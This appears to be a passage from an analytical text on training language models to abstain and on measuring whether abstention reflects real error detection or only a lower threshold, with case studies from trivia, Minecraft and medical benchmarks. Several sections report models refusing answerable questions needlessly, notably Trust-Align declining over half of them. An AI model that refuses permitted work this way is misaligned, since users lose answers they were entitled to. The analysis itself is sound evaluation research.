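Developers can train a model to write "I don't know" itself instead of filtering its answers with an external threshold. They hope it will learn to recognize its own errors on questions it has never seen, but it may only learn to decline more often. The number of correct abstentions rises in both cases, so that count alone can't show which one happened.

Suppose a model declines 40% of the questions it should decline and 5% of those it should answer, and training raises these rates to 80% and 30%. A stricter threshold on the original model might have given the same result, in which case training only moved the model along its existing trade-off curve. If the second rate had stayed at 5%, training would have improved the curve by making the model better at distinguishing the two kinds of question.

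Many curves pass through the single point that a trained model gives. A common way to choose among them is to assume that the model's tendency to decline follows two bell curves of equal width, one for each kind of question. Then

AUC = Φ([z(H) − z(F)] / √2),

where H is the share of questions that the model rightly declines, F is the share that it wrongly declines, Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, and z is the inverse of Φ. In the example, the implied AUC is 0.84 before training and 0.83 after it, so the two points lie on nearly the same curve. Rates of 80% and 5% would imply 0.96. Real curves need not have this shape, so small differences in implied AUC mean little.

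### How developers train refusal

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) describe the best-known method in *R-Tuning*. They asked a model each training question once and put the questions it answered correctly in a "certain" set and the rest in an "uncertain" set. The training text for each question gave the correct answer, asked whether the model was sure, and ended with "I am sure" for the certain set or "I am unsure" for the uncertain one. They then trained the model on this text with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The trained model answers a question and then completes the sentence "I am", and the probability of "sure" contributes to a confidence score. The simpler version described earlier, which replaces the answer with "I don't know", doesn't provide this score.

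These labels are noisy. A model that knows nothing about a question with four options will still guess right a quarter of the time, and the question then counts as known. An, Lou and colleagues (2026) add in *Purging the Gray Zone* that a right answer can be marked wrong because of its formatting. Zhang and colleagues also tried labeling without an answer key. They sampled ten answers to each question and put the half of the questions with the most varied answers in the uncertain set. This generally ranked answers better than the original labels did, but it treats wrong answers that the model gives consistently as knowledge. It also labels half of the questions as uncertain however much the model knows.

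An and colleagues instead remove doubtful cases from the training data. They train a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to predict whether it will answer correctly, then keep only the quarter of the training questions farthest from the classifier's dividing line. If a system looks up documents, the label also has to take them into account. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) trains models to refuse when neither the model's own knowledge nor the retrieved text provides the answer.

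Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same question and makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the other. For a question that the model gets wrong, developers can mark "I don't know" as preferred to the wrong answer. They can also mark a right answer as preferred to a refusal, which trains the model to abstain less.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The scores determine how confident the model should be before it answers. TruthRL rewards a correct answer as much as it penalizes a wrong one, so by the rule derived earlier, the threshold is 50%. A hospital that wanted a different threshold would have to retrain the model.

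Developers can also reward accurate statements of confidence. Suppose a model states confidence c, and loses (1 − c)² points if its answer is right and c² points if it is wrong. If its chance of being right is p, its expected loss is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when c equals p. But the model is scored only on the training questions. If those are trivia questions, it could minimize its loss by learning how often it is right about trivia, and still state confidence far from its actual accuracy on drug interactions.

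### A reward for spotting unanswerable questions

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to abstain and to explain what was missing. They first used supervised fine-tuning on about 4,600 examples, with reasoning written by DeepSeek-V3. They then used reinforcement learning on a set of mostly math problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. The model wrote five replies to each problem, and training favored those that scored above the average of the five. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the scores were as follows.

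| Reply | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" with a wrong explanation | −1 | +0.3 |
| "I don't know" with the right explanation | −1 | +1 |

This reward does not encourage the model to decline answerable questions that it would get wrong. If it recognizes a question as answerable, even a hopeless guess scores at least 0, while declining costs a point. Let a be the chance that the question is answerable, and p the chance of a right answer if it is. A guess earns ap on average. Abstaining with the right explanation earns (1 − a) − a, or 1 − 2a. Abstaining is therefore better only when

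a < 1/(2 + p).

Under this reward, a model with no chance of answering correctly should still guess unless it thinks the question is more likely unanswerable than answerable. The reward suits the question about the dog's weight but favors a guess on the birthday question.

Liang and colleagues tested their model on held-out questions from the same collections as the supervised examples, and on test problems from the math set. Before training, the model declined 9.4% of the unanswerable questions and 18.8% of the answerable ones, which is worse than chance. After training, it declined 68.1% of the unanswerable questions and 20.4% of the answerable ones, raising the implied AUC from 0.38 to 0.82. This is a large improvement, at least on questions like those in training.

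By contrast, removing the penalty for needless refusals mainly changed how often the model declined, rather than how well it told unanswerable questions from answerable ones. Without the penalty, it declined 82.4% of the unanswerable questions and 36.2% of the answerable ones, which again implies an AUC of 0.82.

Abstain-R1 declined more unanswerable questions than DeepSeek-R1, 68.1% against 52.2%, but it also declined more answerable ones, 20.4% against 8.5%. The implied AUCs are 0.82 for Abstain-R1 and 0.84 for DeepSeek-R1, so the two models distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions about equally well. That is a good result for a 3-billion-parameter model compared with a far larger one, but Abstain-R1's extra correct abstentions come from its lower threshold for declining.

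Prompting alone produced some of the improvement. With five worked examples in its prompt, one of them unanswerable, the original model declined 59.2% of the unanswerable questions and 23.2% of the answerable ones, which implies an AUC of 0.75.

### Whether refusal is a general skill

Zhang and colleagues called refusal a "meta-skill" that carries over to other tasks. In one set of experiments, they trained models on half of the subjects in a dataset and tested them on the other half, comparing R-Tuning with ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions. Across two datasets and three model sizes, R-Tuning ranked answers on the unfamiliar subjects better in four of the six comparisons. The gain was large only for the 13-billion-parameter model, whose average precision rose from 64 to 77 on one dataset and from 67 to 77 on the other. For the 7-billion-parameter model, average precision fell from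 78 to 75 on one of the datasets.

Average precision also depends on how many answers are right, since ranking answers at random gives a score about equal to the model's accuracy. A higher score could come from more right answers rather than a better sense of which answers are right. The main evidence that the skill is general is an experiment in which models trained on five datasets did better on a sixth, HaluEval-QA. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one unfamiliar dataset.

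In a broader test, An and colleagues trained two models on TriviaQA and tested them on it and on three unfamiliar collections: search queries from Natural Questions, science exam questions from SciQ, and deliberately hard short factual questions from SimpleQA. Their combined score, out of 100, is high only if a model both answers the questions it originally got right and declines those it got wrong. The table compares the results of training with those of a prompt that only asks the model to abstain when uncertain.

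| Model and method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, prompt only | 48.8 | 58.7 | 10.4 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, R-Tuning | 74.4 | 58.7 | 63.5 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, doubtful cases removed | 77.1 | 64.0 | 68.3 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, prompt only | 63.2 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, R-Tuning | 75.0 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, doubtful cases removed | 77.6 | 61.6 | 59.8 | 21.7 |

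R-Tuning raised Qwen3's score by about 12 points on TriviaQA but changed it by between −1 and +2 points on the other collections. Removing doubtful cases raised the score by 14 points on TriviaQA and about 2 elsewhere. Most of Qwen3's gain from training was therefore limited to the kind of question it was trained on.

Llama's results are less uniform. On Natural Questions, R-Tuning gave the same combined score as prompting, but the score for answering known questions fell from 61 to 47 while the score for declining unknown ones rose from 56 to 78. This looks like a move along the trade-off curve between answering and declining. On SciQ the gain was very large because Llama had hardly ever declined a science question when prompted, so a simple increase in caution could have produced much of it.

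Results on SimpleQA show that a high base error rate can make an abstention policy look better than it is. After R-Tuning, Llama scored 96 for declining questions it did not know, but a model that knew only 5% of the answers would score 97 by declining everything. Llama's score for answering questions it did know was 14.6 both with the prompt alone and after R-Tuning.

The internal-activity classifier was also trained on TriviaQA. When An and colleagues used its predictions to label questions as known or unknown, without discarding any, the results were sometimes better than R-Tuning's and sometimes worse. Removing the doubtful cases helped more consistently. However, the classifier only selected training data. The fine-tuned model decided when to abstain on the new collections, so these results do not show how well the classifier would detect errors there.

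### Abstain-R1 on unfamiliar subjects

Liang and colleagues report that their model's abstention carries over to domains it wasn't trained on. The table of their results shows how much this varies by subject. The first number in each pair is for the original model and the second is for Abstain-R1.

| Questions | Unanswerable, declined | Answerable, declined | Implied AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, the main subject of training | 6.4%, 68.6% | 4.5%, 0.4% | 0.55, 0.99 |
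| World knowledge, in the supervised examples | 20.5%, 58.5% | 21.5%, 39.0% | 0.49, 0.64 |
| PopQA, facts about people and things | 35.8%, 60.6% | 8.6%, 12.0% | 0.76, 0.85 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 15.0%, 14.6% | 4.6%, 2.6% | 0.68, 0.74 |
| Carnatic music | 39.7%, 45.5% | 35.4%, 38.9% | 0.53, 0.55 |

Training nearly eliminated needless refusals in math but almost doubled them in world knowledge. The last three rows come from a benchmark not used in training. PopQA gives the best evidence of transfer, since the model declined far more unanswerable questions and only slightly more answerable ones.

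Liang and colleagues also point to Carnatic music, a South Indian classical tradition that few training texts discuss. Correct abstentions rose by 5.8 percentage points, but needless refusals rose by 3.5, and the model could barely distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones before or after training. Training made it slightly more cautious on the subject, which may have been partly sensible because it answered only about 20% of the answerable questions correctly. But its accuracy on those it attempted rose only from 31% to 33%.

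On SelfAware, another unfamiliar benchmark, the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined rose from 82.3% to 91.4%. Liang and colleagues do not report how often it declined answerable questions there, so the increase could reflect better recognition of unanswerable questions or a greater tendency to decline questions in general.

Abstain-R1 declined 53% of unanswerable medical questions, compared with none for the original model, but its needless refusals rose from 5% to 11%. The result is not evidence of transfer, because the questions came from MediQ, a benchmark of clinical cases that also supplied some of the supervised training examples. It does suggest that training on incomplete medical cases helps a model recognize others of the same kind.

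### A test on facts newer than the models

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) used questions about the video game Minecraft to test Abstain-R1 and two other models trained to abstain. The models had access to passages from the game's wiki as it stood in March 2025. Of the 1,000 questions, 700 had answers in that version, and 300 did not because they concerned features whose pages appeared later. For example, one of the 300 was how many armor points a horse gets from copper armor, when the old pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond.

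A player with the current game could answer the 300 questions that Thakur and colleagues call unanswerable. In the terms used here, most are would-be errors, like the birthday question, but a few are not, because a model can sometimes guess the answer from older rules of the game. Without looking anything up, the best model, GPT-OSS 120B, scored about 20%.

The other two models were versions of Trust-Align, which uses preference training to make a model answer only from retrieved documents. Trust-Align 3B and Abstain-R1 started from the same Qwen2.5 model.

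| System | New features, declined | Answerable questions attempted | Implied AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, ordinary prompt | 35.7% | about 98% | 0.87 |
| Original model, Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.7% | 75.9% | 0.84 |
| Abstain-R1 | 87.7% | 73.1% | 0.90 |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 0.78 |

(The 98% follows from the original model's accuracy of 49.1% on all answerable questions and 50.3% on those it attempted.)

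Trust-Align's correct abstentions rose from 35.7% to 89.3%, but it stopped attempting more than half of the questions it could have answered. Its training was meant to make it decline whenever the documents did not contain the answer, which is a stricter rule than the benchmark's. That rule explains only a small part of the drop in attempts, because the search returned the passage containing the answer for 91% of the answerable questions.

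Trust-Align training mostly made these models refuse more often, with only weak selection for the questions they were likely to get wrong. The original model scored 43.2% on the 395 answerable questions that Trust-Align declined, and 49.1% on all 700. Trust-Align therefore withheld about 63% of the original model's errors and 50% of its right answers, whereas declining the same number at random would have withheld 56% of each. Accuracy on the questions it attempted was 52.2%, barely above the original model's 50.3%. For the 7-billion-parameter version, accuracy on attempted questions fell from 60.5% to 57.4%.

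In Abstain-R1, by contrast, the prompt alone raised the original model's correct abstentions by 40 percentage points and accounted for nearly all of the drop in attempted questions. The model's implied AUC is similar under both prompts, which suggests that changing the prompt mostly moved the threshold. Training then raised correct abstentions by another 12 points and lowered attempts by only 2.8 points. To reach the same rate of correct abstention by declining more questions at random, the original model would have had to withhold about half of its remaining answers, which would have cut its attempts to 38%.

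Thakur and colleagues nevertheless conclude that fine-tuning moves models along the trade-off rather than beyond it. They compare each model with the best results from 40 other configurations, many of them much larger models. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched Abstain-R1 on correct abstentions and attempted 78.7% of the answerable questions. As the researchers acknowledge, the frontier formed by these best results does not come from varying one model's threshold. A small model can therefore improve on its own curve without passing the best larger models, as Abstain-R1 seems to have done.

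This is the better evidence that Abstain-R1's training transfers, because the training included neither Minecraft nor retrieved documents. But the gain is far smaller than the rise from 35.7% to 87.7%. Abstain-R1 was right on about 61% of the answerable questions it attempted, compared with 50% for the original model under the ordinary prompt. Abstain-R1's prompt also makes it reason before answering, which could raise accuracy without improving its judgment about when to abstain.

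### Missing context in medicine and science

Most training does not aim at abstention, but its side effects on abstention may matter more in practice than training that does. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on AbstentionBench, a set of more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets that call for abstention. These include questions with no known answer, false premises, outdated facts, matters of opinion, unclear intentions and missing context. The main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstains.

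Recall was close to perfect on a small set of "known unknowns", such as questions about future events or unsolved problems, and close to zero on MediQ. A model's recall on one kind of question is therefore a poor guide to its recall on another. Model size made almost no difference to recall. Llama 3.1 averaged 66% with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion.

Kirichenko and colleagues made the medical and science questions that call for abstention by deleting text from existing questions. They kept each original to test accuracy and added a shortened copy to test abstention. For MediQ, they removed all information about the patient from the copy. For GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they selected items with some text before the final question and kept only that question and the answer options in the copy. If an item included a description of a reaction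 followed by "Which product forms?", the copy would include only "Which product forms?" and the answer options.

Questions should be easiest to recognize as unanswerable when the whole case is deleted. Doctors are more likely to leave out one laboratory value than the whole case, so failure on MediQ is a worse sign than it may first appear. However, answer options could encourage a model to guess, and deleting the case doesn't always make a question unanswerable. Kirichenko and colleagues rejected a different dataset, built from search queries, because many of its questions made sense and had answers without their context.

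Another language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and its instructions included the label for whether the question called for one. This is a lack of blinding, a flaw that Ransohoff and Feinstein criticized in diagnostic studies. Seeing the label could have led the grader to count borderline replies as abstentions when abstaining was correct and as answers when it wasn't. This bias may have contributed to the near-perfect precision on most datasets, where models rarely seemed to abstain when they should have answered. It cannot easily explain the poor recall on MediQ, because it would have raised recall.

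### The effect of reasoning training

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models that developers had fine-tuned to make them.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall of abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, made from it | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1, made from it | 80% | 43% |

Reasoning training lowered recall by 20 and 28 percentage points, a reported average of 24. Recall fell even on the math and science datasets, where these models are supposed to be strongest. The models often invented the missing information. Their written reasoning expressed doubt more often than their final answers did, so some uncertainty was present but did not lead to abstention. Giving s1.1 more room to reason raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

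Other results from the same benchmark suggest that reinforcement learning does not always lower recall this much. Tülu 3's developers released a version of the models after each stage of training, and the final stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, lowered average recall by only 1 or 2 points. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, had a recall of 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69%. The large drops may therefore depend on how developers made the other two reasoning models.

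A system prompt that listed situations calling for abstention raised recall for both reasoning and ordinary models with little loss of precision. The drop after reasoning training may therefore be partly because models became more reluctant to abstain. But models rarely abstained needlessly to begin with, so the published averages can't distinguish this reluctance from models becoming worse at recognizing when to abstain.

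The models in AbstentionBench date from early 2025 or before, but Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models, some from 2026. Neither size nor release date was clearly related to how often models declined questions about new game features. With one round of retrieval, Gemma 4 31B declined 83% of these questions and attempted 96% of the answerable questions. Qwen3.5 27B declined 36% of the questions about new features, or 16% when it reasoned before answering. Thakur and colleagues did not test the largest closed models of late 2026.

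In the thirteen models that could run with or without reasoning, turning reasoning on lowered correct abstentions by an average of 14 percentage points when the models had no documents. Just over half of the lost abstentions became denials that the feature existed, such as a claim that copper horse armor is not a real item. Thakur and colleagues count these denials as failures, since a model cannot know what the developers added later. Counting them as abstentions would change the result for reasoning. AbstentionBench's grading is more lenient toward replies that challenge a question's premise, so the drop in abstention found there probably has a different cause.

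When models were given documents, the average effect of reasoning nearly disappeared because it had opposite effects on different models. Reasoning cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's correct abstentions from 88% to 74% but raised the share of answerable questions it attempted from 79% to 96%, so it became less cautious without getting worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Gemma 4 31B's correct abstentions fell from 83% to 65%, while the share of answerable questions it attempted barely changed, which is a loss under this benchmark's scoring.

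Retrieving documents helped far more than the training methods did. One round of retrieval raised average correct abstentions across the 40 configurations from 17% to 56%, while attempts at answerable questions rose from 91% to 97%. But when models could ask for up to two further rounds, correct abstentions fell to 46%, with almost no gain in accuracy. For example, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined a question about a new creature called the Sulfur Cube after one search, but after searching further it found a page about the Magma Cube and answered as if they were the same.

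Familiar detail in the question itself had a similar effect. Each question began with a short scene from the game, such as a player riding a horse toward a fence. When Thakur and colleagues removed the scenes, correct abstentions rose from 51% to 57% on average, and all 10 models improved. The models still attempted about the same share of answerable questions, so the shorter questions did not simply make them more cautious. This resembles a spectrum effect, because only the material around the missing fact changed. A benchmark of bare questions would overstate how often these models abstain when users describe a whole situation, as doctors usually do when describing a patient.

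## Evidence from medical questions

Clinical trial reports describe the patients who took part so that doctors can judge whether the results apply to other patients. Developers of health benchmarks rarely describe their questions in this way. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) did so for six public benchmarks of questions from the general public. They removed 1,327 of the 20,034 questions because they seemed to come from health professionals, then labeled the remaining 18,707 by 16 features, including the patient's age, the medical topic, what the person wanted to know and how urgent the problem seemed. They used simple rules to label the questions about fitness-tracker data and used GPT-5.2 to label the rest. Two physicians checked the labels on a sample of 80 questions and considered about 97% of the labels reasonable.

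The table compares the purpose of the questions with the reasons people gave in a US national survey for visiting a doctor's office.

| Purpose | Benchmark questions | Office visits |
|---|---|---|
| New symptoms | 24.2% | 24% |
| Managing a chronic disease | 5.5% | 39% |
| Prevention | 2.7% | 23% |

Another 29% of the questions asked for general health education, and 21% were about wellness, mostly exercise and sleep. Laboratory results appeared in 5.2% of questions and text copied from a medical record in 0.6%. Only 73 questions mentioned suicidal thoughts, and 62 of those came from a single benchmark of forum posts.

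Office visits are only a rough comparison, since people may ask a chatbot about things they would never take to a doctor. The age figures also understate how many questions concern older people and children. Only 4.6% were classified as being about someone 65 or older and 6.4% about a child, but questions that gave no age were counted as being about adults under 65. Short search queries seldom give an age, and the typical question in one of the benchmarks is seven words long.

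The share of low-risk questions also differs greatly between benchmarks. It was 97.5% in HealthSearchQA, a set of search queries, and 32.3% in MedRedQA, a set of forum posts. If a policy had a selective error of 2% on low-risk questions and 15% on the rest, and answered the same share of each, its overall selective error would be 2.3% on HealthSearchQA and 10.8% on MedRedQA. A hospital could use either figure only if it knew how the mix of its own questions compared.

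One of the 16 features is directly relevant to abstention: whether a question is too vague to answer without asking for more information. Its labels are also the least reliable. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same label to 92.8% of 4,967 questions from the HealthBench benchmark, but one label was so much more common than the other that they would have agreed on about 91% by chance. The analysis therefore cannot establish how many of the questions are too vague to answer without more detail.

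Rajkomar and colleagues argue that the benchmarks provide no evidence on whether models do worse on the kinds of question the benchmarks lack. They did not test this themselves.

### Exam questions with one fact removed

The medical questions in AbstentionBench, on which models almost never abstained, leave out the patient entirely. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) removed a single fact from each question, which is closer to what a doctor might forget to mention. They used 1,007 questions from MedQA, which draws on medical licensing exams, and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions. GPT-4.1-mini picked the fact whose removal would most obscure the right answer and rewrote the question without it. The researchers then tested models on both versions of each question, each with and without an added option to abstain. The results cover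 about 700 questions from each set.

Machcha and colleagues report accuracy and abstention rates, from which selective error can be calculated. For example, when Qwen2.5-7B had the option to abstain, it got 38.1% of the complete MedQA questions right and abstained on 38.2%. It got the remaining 23.7% wrong, which is 38.4% of the questions it answered. The table gives the same calculation for six models on MedQA, prompted without worked examples or a request for step-by-step reasoning.

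| Model | Complete: error without the option | Abstained | Selective error | Fact removed: error without the option | Abstained | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 38.2% | 38.4% | 57.2% | 48.9% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38.9% | 13.1% | 37.0% | 52.3% | 21.4% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.5% | 7.6% | 42.7% | 53.1% | 13.2% | 52.4% |
| Phi-4 | 30.9% | 1.3% | 32.2% | 45.5% | 3.3% | 46.6% |
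| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.9% | 2.7% | 29.4% | 43.8% | 3.6% | 45.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.9% | 0% | 20.0% | 30.9% | 0% | 34.9% |

The option to abstain did very little to reduce errors. Only Qwen2.5-7B made noticeably fewer errors among its answers, and it did so by declining more than a third of the complete questions. Qwen3-8B abstained on 7.6% of the complete questions, but its error rate among the questions it answered rose from 40.5% to 42.7%. If it had abstained only on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, the rate would have fallen to 35.6%. Some error rates may have risen because an extra option can change which answer a model prefers.

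Removing a fact is the kind of shift described earlier, because it makes the questions harder and raises the base error rate. Assuming each model's underlying answers stayed the same when it could abstain, Qwen2.5-7B's sensitivity rose from 48% to 54% and its specificity fell from 70% to 58%. Under the same assumption, Qwen2.5-14B's sensitivity rose from 17% to 26% and its specificity fell from 90% to 84%. The sensitivity and specificity of clinical tests usually change in the same directions as disease becomes more common.

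A developer who had measured these two models on complete questions, and then updated only the base error rate, would have predicted selective errors of 49.7% and 50.3% on the altered questions. The actual figures were 51.1% and 49.3%. The predictions were close, but they provide little evidence about transfer in general. The models' abstentions barely separated right answers from wrong ones, so selective error had to stay close to the base error rate and was easy to predict.

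The models were also poor at detecting missing information. The five open models' abstention rates on altered and complete questions give implied AUCs of 0.53 to 0.61, by the formula used for trained refusal. These figures are slightly too low because some altered questions did not call for abstention. Human annotators checked 49 altered questions and judged that a clinician would abstain on 38 (78%). Correcting for this would raise Qwen2.5-7B's implied AUC only from 0.58 to 0.60.

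In the same check, Qwen models abstained on 5 of the 38 questions that the annotators judged to call for abstention and on 2 of the other 11. Machcha and colleagues conclude from the precision of 71% (5 of 7 abstentions) that the models rarely abstain unnecessarily. But abstaining at random would have had an expected precision of 78%, because 38 of the 49 questions called for abstention. Seven abstentions are too few to tell whether the models did better or worse than chance.

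The results for the GPT models are hard to interpret. All four have an abstention rate of exactly zero in every condition. The prompt may explain this, because it discouraged abstention by telling models to "make your best effort and select the correct answer". GPT-4o abstained on 57% of multiple-choice questions in the experiment described earlier, which used a different prompt. Yet GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy on complete MedQA questions fell from 54% to 41% when the researchers added the abstain option. If the model never chose that option, then just adding it made the model get another 13% of the questions wrong. A simpler explanation would be that the scoring counted its abstentions as wrong answers.

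Machcha and colleagues also conclude that offering an abstain option increases models' uncertainty more than removing a fact does. They measured uncertainty as the number of options a list needs to contain the right answer 90% of the time. Adding an option can lengthen that list even if the model's confidence doesn't change. When the researchers prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step, its list included all five options without the abstain option and all six with it, so neither list ruled out any answers.

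The wording of an abstain option also affects how often models choose it. In the medical tests of *CLEAR* (2026), models abstained most often when the option was worded as an outright rejection of the other answers, less often when it was an admission of not knowing, and least often when it was a request for help from others. With the request for help, average abstention fell below the rate expected from random choice, and frontier models had the largest drops. A hospital would probably want the model to ask for help, so a threshold measured with a differently worded option could be far off.

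### Radiology reports

Models in Machcha's experiment seemed much better at noticing missing facts when the prompt included worked examples, but they may simply have followed the examples. With four examples, Qwen3-8B abstained on 6% of the complete MedQA questions and 29% of the altered ones, for an implied AUC of 0.76. However, abstaining was never the right answer in the examples shown with complete questions, while it was right in about a quarter of the pool used with altered ones.

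Sinha and McDonald (2026), in *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, measured the effect of such an example on the same test questions. They used RadQA, a set of 614 questions about 104 real radiology reports. Physicians wrote the questions after seeing only the referral, so 154 of them naturally have no answer in the reports. Sinha and McDonald told 13 models to copy the shortest passage that answered the question or to mark the question as unanswerable. They scored each answer by F1, which measures word overlap with the physicians' answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

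The table shows results for five of the models with no examples in the prompt. The overall F1 counts a correct abstention as 1.

| Model | Overall F1 | Unanswerable, answered | Answerable, declined | Implied AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.748 | 12.3% | 10.0% | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.717 | 11.7% | 12.8% | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.714 | 16.2% | 5.7% | 0.97 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.710 | 22.7% | 6.1% | 0.95 |
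| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.676 | 26.0% | 13.0% | 0.89 |

These models recognized unanswerable questions far better than the models in Machcha's experiment did. Many are newer and larger, and their instructions plainly allowed them to decline. The task is also easier, since the model only has to check whether a given text contains something, whereas a doctor's question with a missing fact gives no sign of what is missing. SQuAD's unanswerable questions test much the same skill on Wikipedia. The radiology results are therefore encouraging for systems that look up answers in records, though Sinha and McDonald did not transfer a policy from another benchmark.

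Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick have almost the same F1 and the same implied AUC, but Maverick answered about twice as many unanswerable questions. A hospital that chose between them by F1 would miss this difference.

Sinha and McDonald then added examples to the prompt one at a time. The first two were answerable questions. The last was an unanswerable question about stones in the gallbladder, paired with a report of a bile duct stone in a patient whose gallbladder had been removed. Adding this last example raised the average share of answerable questions that models declined from 10.5% to 14.2%, and lowered the share of unanswerable questions that they answered from 17.1% to 14.3%. The implied AUC went from 0.94 to 0.93, which is consistent with a change of threshold.

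The researchers checked this more directly by looking at the answers the models withdrew. The unanswerable example caused 272 new abstentions on answerable questions across the 13 models. If the models had become better at spotting their own weak answers, the withdrawn answers should have been worse than the rest. Their average F1 had been 0.70, compared with 0.75 for the answers the models kept. After adjusting for differences between models, the withdrawn answers scored 0.035 lower, with a confidence interval from 0.084 lower to 0.014 higher. The models may have been somewhat more likely to withdraw weak answers, but 76% of the withdrawn answers had an F1 of at least 0.5.

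The models stopped giving 73 false answers to unanswerable questions but gave 18 new ones, a net reduction of 55, of which Llama 4 Scout accounted for 34. Only 7 of the 13 models answered a smaller share of the unanswerable questions, while 12 abstained needlessly more often.

Whether this was a bad trade depends on how much harm errors do. About 207 of the withdrawn answers were good, if an F1 of 0.5 counts as good, and 65 were poor. The example also removed 55 false answers, so in total it removed about 120 bad answers and 207 good ones. That would be worthwhile if a bad answer does more than 1.7 times as much harm as a good one does good, which is plausible in radiology. (This leaves out a smaller number of answerable questions that the example led models to answer.) A stricter threshold can therefore be the right choice even if the model is no better at judging its own answers. The result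 also rests on a single example, in which the report mentioned something very close to what the question asked about. A question about something wholly absent from the report might have had a different effect.

Sinha and McDonald also tried to improve the decision to answer or abstain. They kept a model's answer only if enough of the other 12 models had also answered the question. They chose this threshold using half of the reports and tested it on the other half. With no examples in the prompt, the share of unanswerable questions that models answered fell by 4.0 percentage points, while needless abstention rose by only 1.0 point. For DeepSeek V3.2, which had one of the highest shares, the drop was 14.4 points. Tan and colleagues had likewise found that a second model helps catch errors that the first one repeats. However, Sinha and McDonald's method requires 13 models to read every question,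 and requiring only one other model to agree worked less well.

### From licensing exams to medical records

Reports on medical AI often compare high exam scores with low scores on clinical work. *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care*, an announcement by the hospital group Mass General Brigham, reports that the highest-performing model scored 92 on medical exams and 44.8% on a benchmark of clinical text. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) repeats the figures and adds that the model handled fewer than half of the clinical tasks.

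The figures come from *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which tested 95 models on 87 tasks drawn from health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. They belong to two different models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 92 on exam questions in an earlier study and 44.2 on BRIDGE, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 44.8 on BRIDGE. Treating the figures as one model's scores hardly changes the size of the gap. The more serious problem is that 44.8 averages different measures for different kinds of task, so it is not the percentage of tasks or questions the model got right. The best score also varies enormously from one kind of task to another.

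| Kind of task | Best score, no examples in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether one statement follows from another | 87.6 |
| Sorting texts into categories | 70.9 |
| Finding medical terms in a text | 49.4 |
| Summarizing | 34.7 |
| Answering questions in free text | 18.4 |
| Assigning standard medical codes | 9.9 |

Summaries are scored by their resemblance to a reference text, so a score of 34.7 does not mean that a summary is 65% wrong, and a good summary in different words could score badly. Some of the gap also comes from models not knowing what form of answer the benchmark expects. Adding five randomly chosen examples to the prompt raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 43.8 to 55.5, the best overall. BRIDGE scores therefore reflect a change of task as much as a rise in the base error rate, and BRIDGE does not measure abstention.

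Sorting texts into categories is probably the closest of these tasks to a multiple-choice exam. Suppose the base error rate is 8% on an exam and 29% on such a task, and a policy withholds 60% of would-be errors and 7% of right answers on both. The selective error, meaning the error rate among the answers given, would then rise from 3.6% on the exam to about 15% on the sorting task. The drop in accuracy alone would roughly quadruple the selective error, even if the policy worked as well on clinical text as on the exam.

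### When patients ask the questions

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied a different change, from a question written by doctors to one typed by a patient. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. They asked the participants to imagine themselves in a scenario, choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered.

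| Share of cases in which at least one relevant condition appears | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's reply to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In the model's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

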